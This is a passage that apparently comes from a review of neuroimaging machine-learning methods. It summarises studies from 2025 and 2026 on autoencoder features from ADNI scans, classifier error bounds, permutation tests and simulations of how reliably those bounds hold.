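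The group returned to autoencoders in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging* (Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues, 2025). They trained one on scans of 818 people from ADNI without using the diagnoses. They then fitted linear classifiers to the features from all 818 people and compared an upper bound on the error with chance, treating permutation tests as an optional addition. Such a test would not require retraining the autoencoder, but it would require refitting PLS, one of the study's methods for simplifying the features, each time the diagnoses were shuffled.

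*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026), the most recent study, tests the bounds. For each setting, it simulates 60 samples and counts how often the true error is below each type of bound. The 2021 study lacked this kind of evidence. In the main simulation, the classifiers had only two features and a true accuracy of about 78%. Simple bounds that don't account for the fitting of the classifier held about as often as intended, though they might not with 20 features and PLS. A stricter bound, which accounts for fitting and scoring a classifier on the same cases, guaranteed nothing with 200 cases or fewer and showed that the classifier was better than chance only with 5,000.
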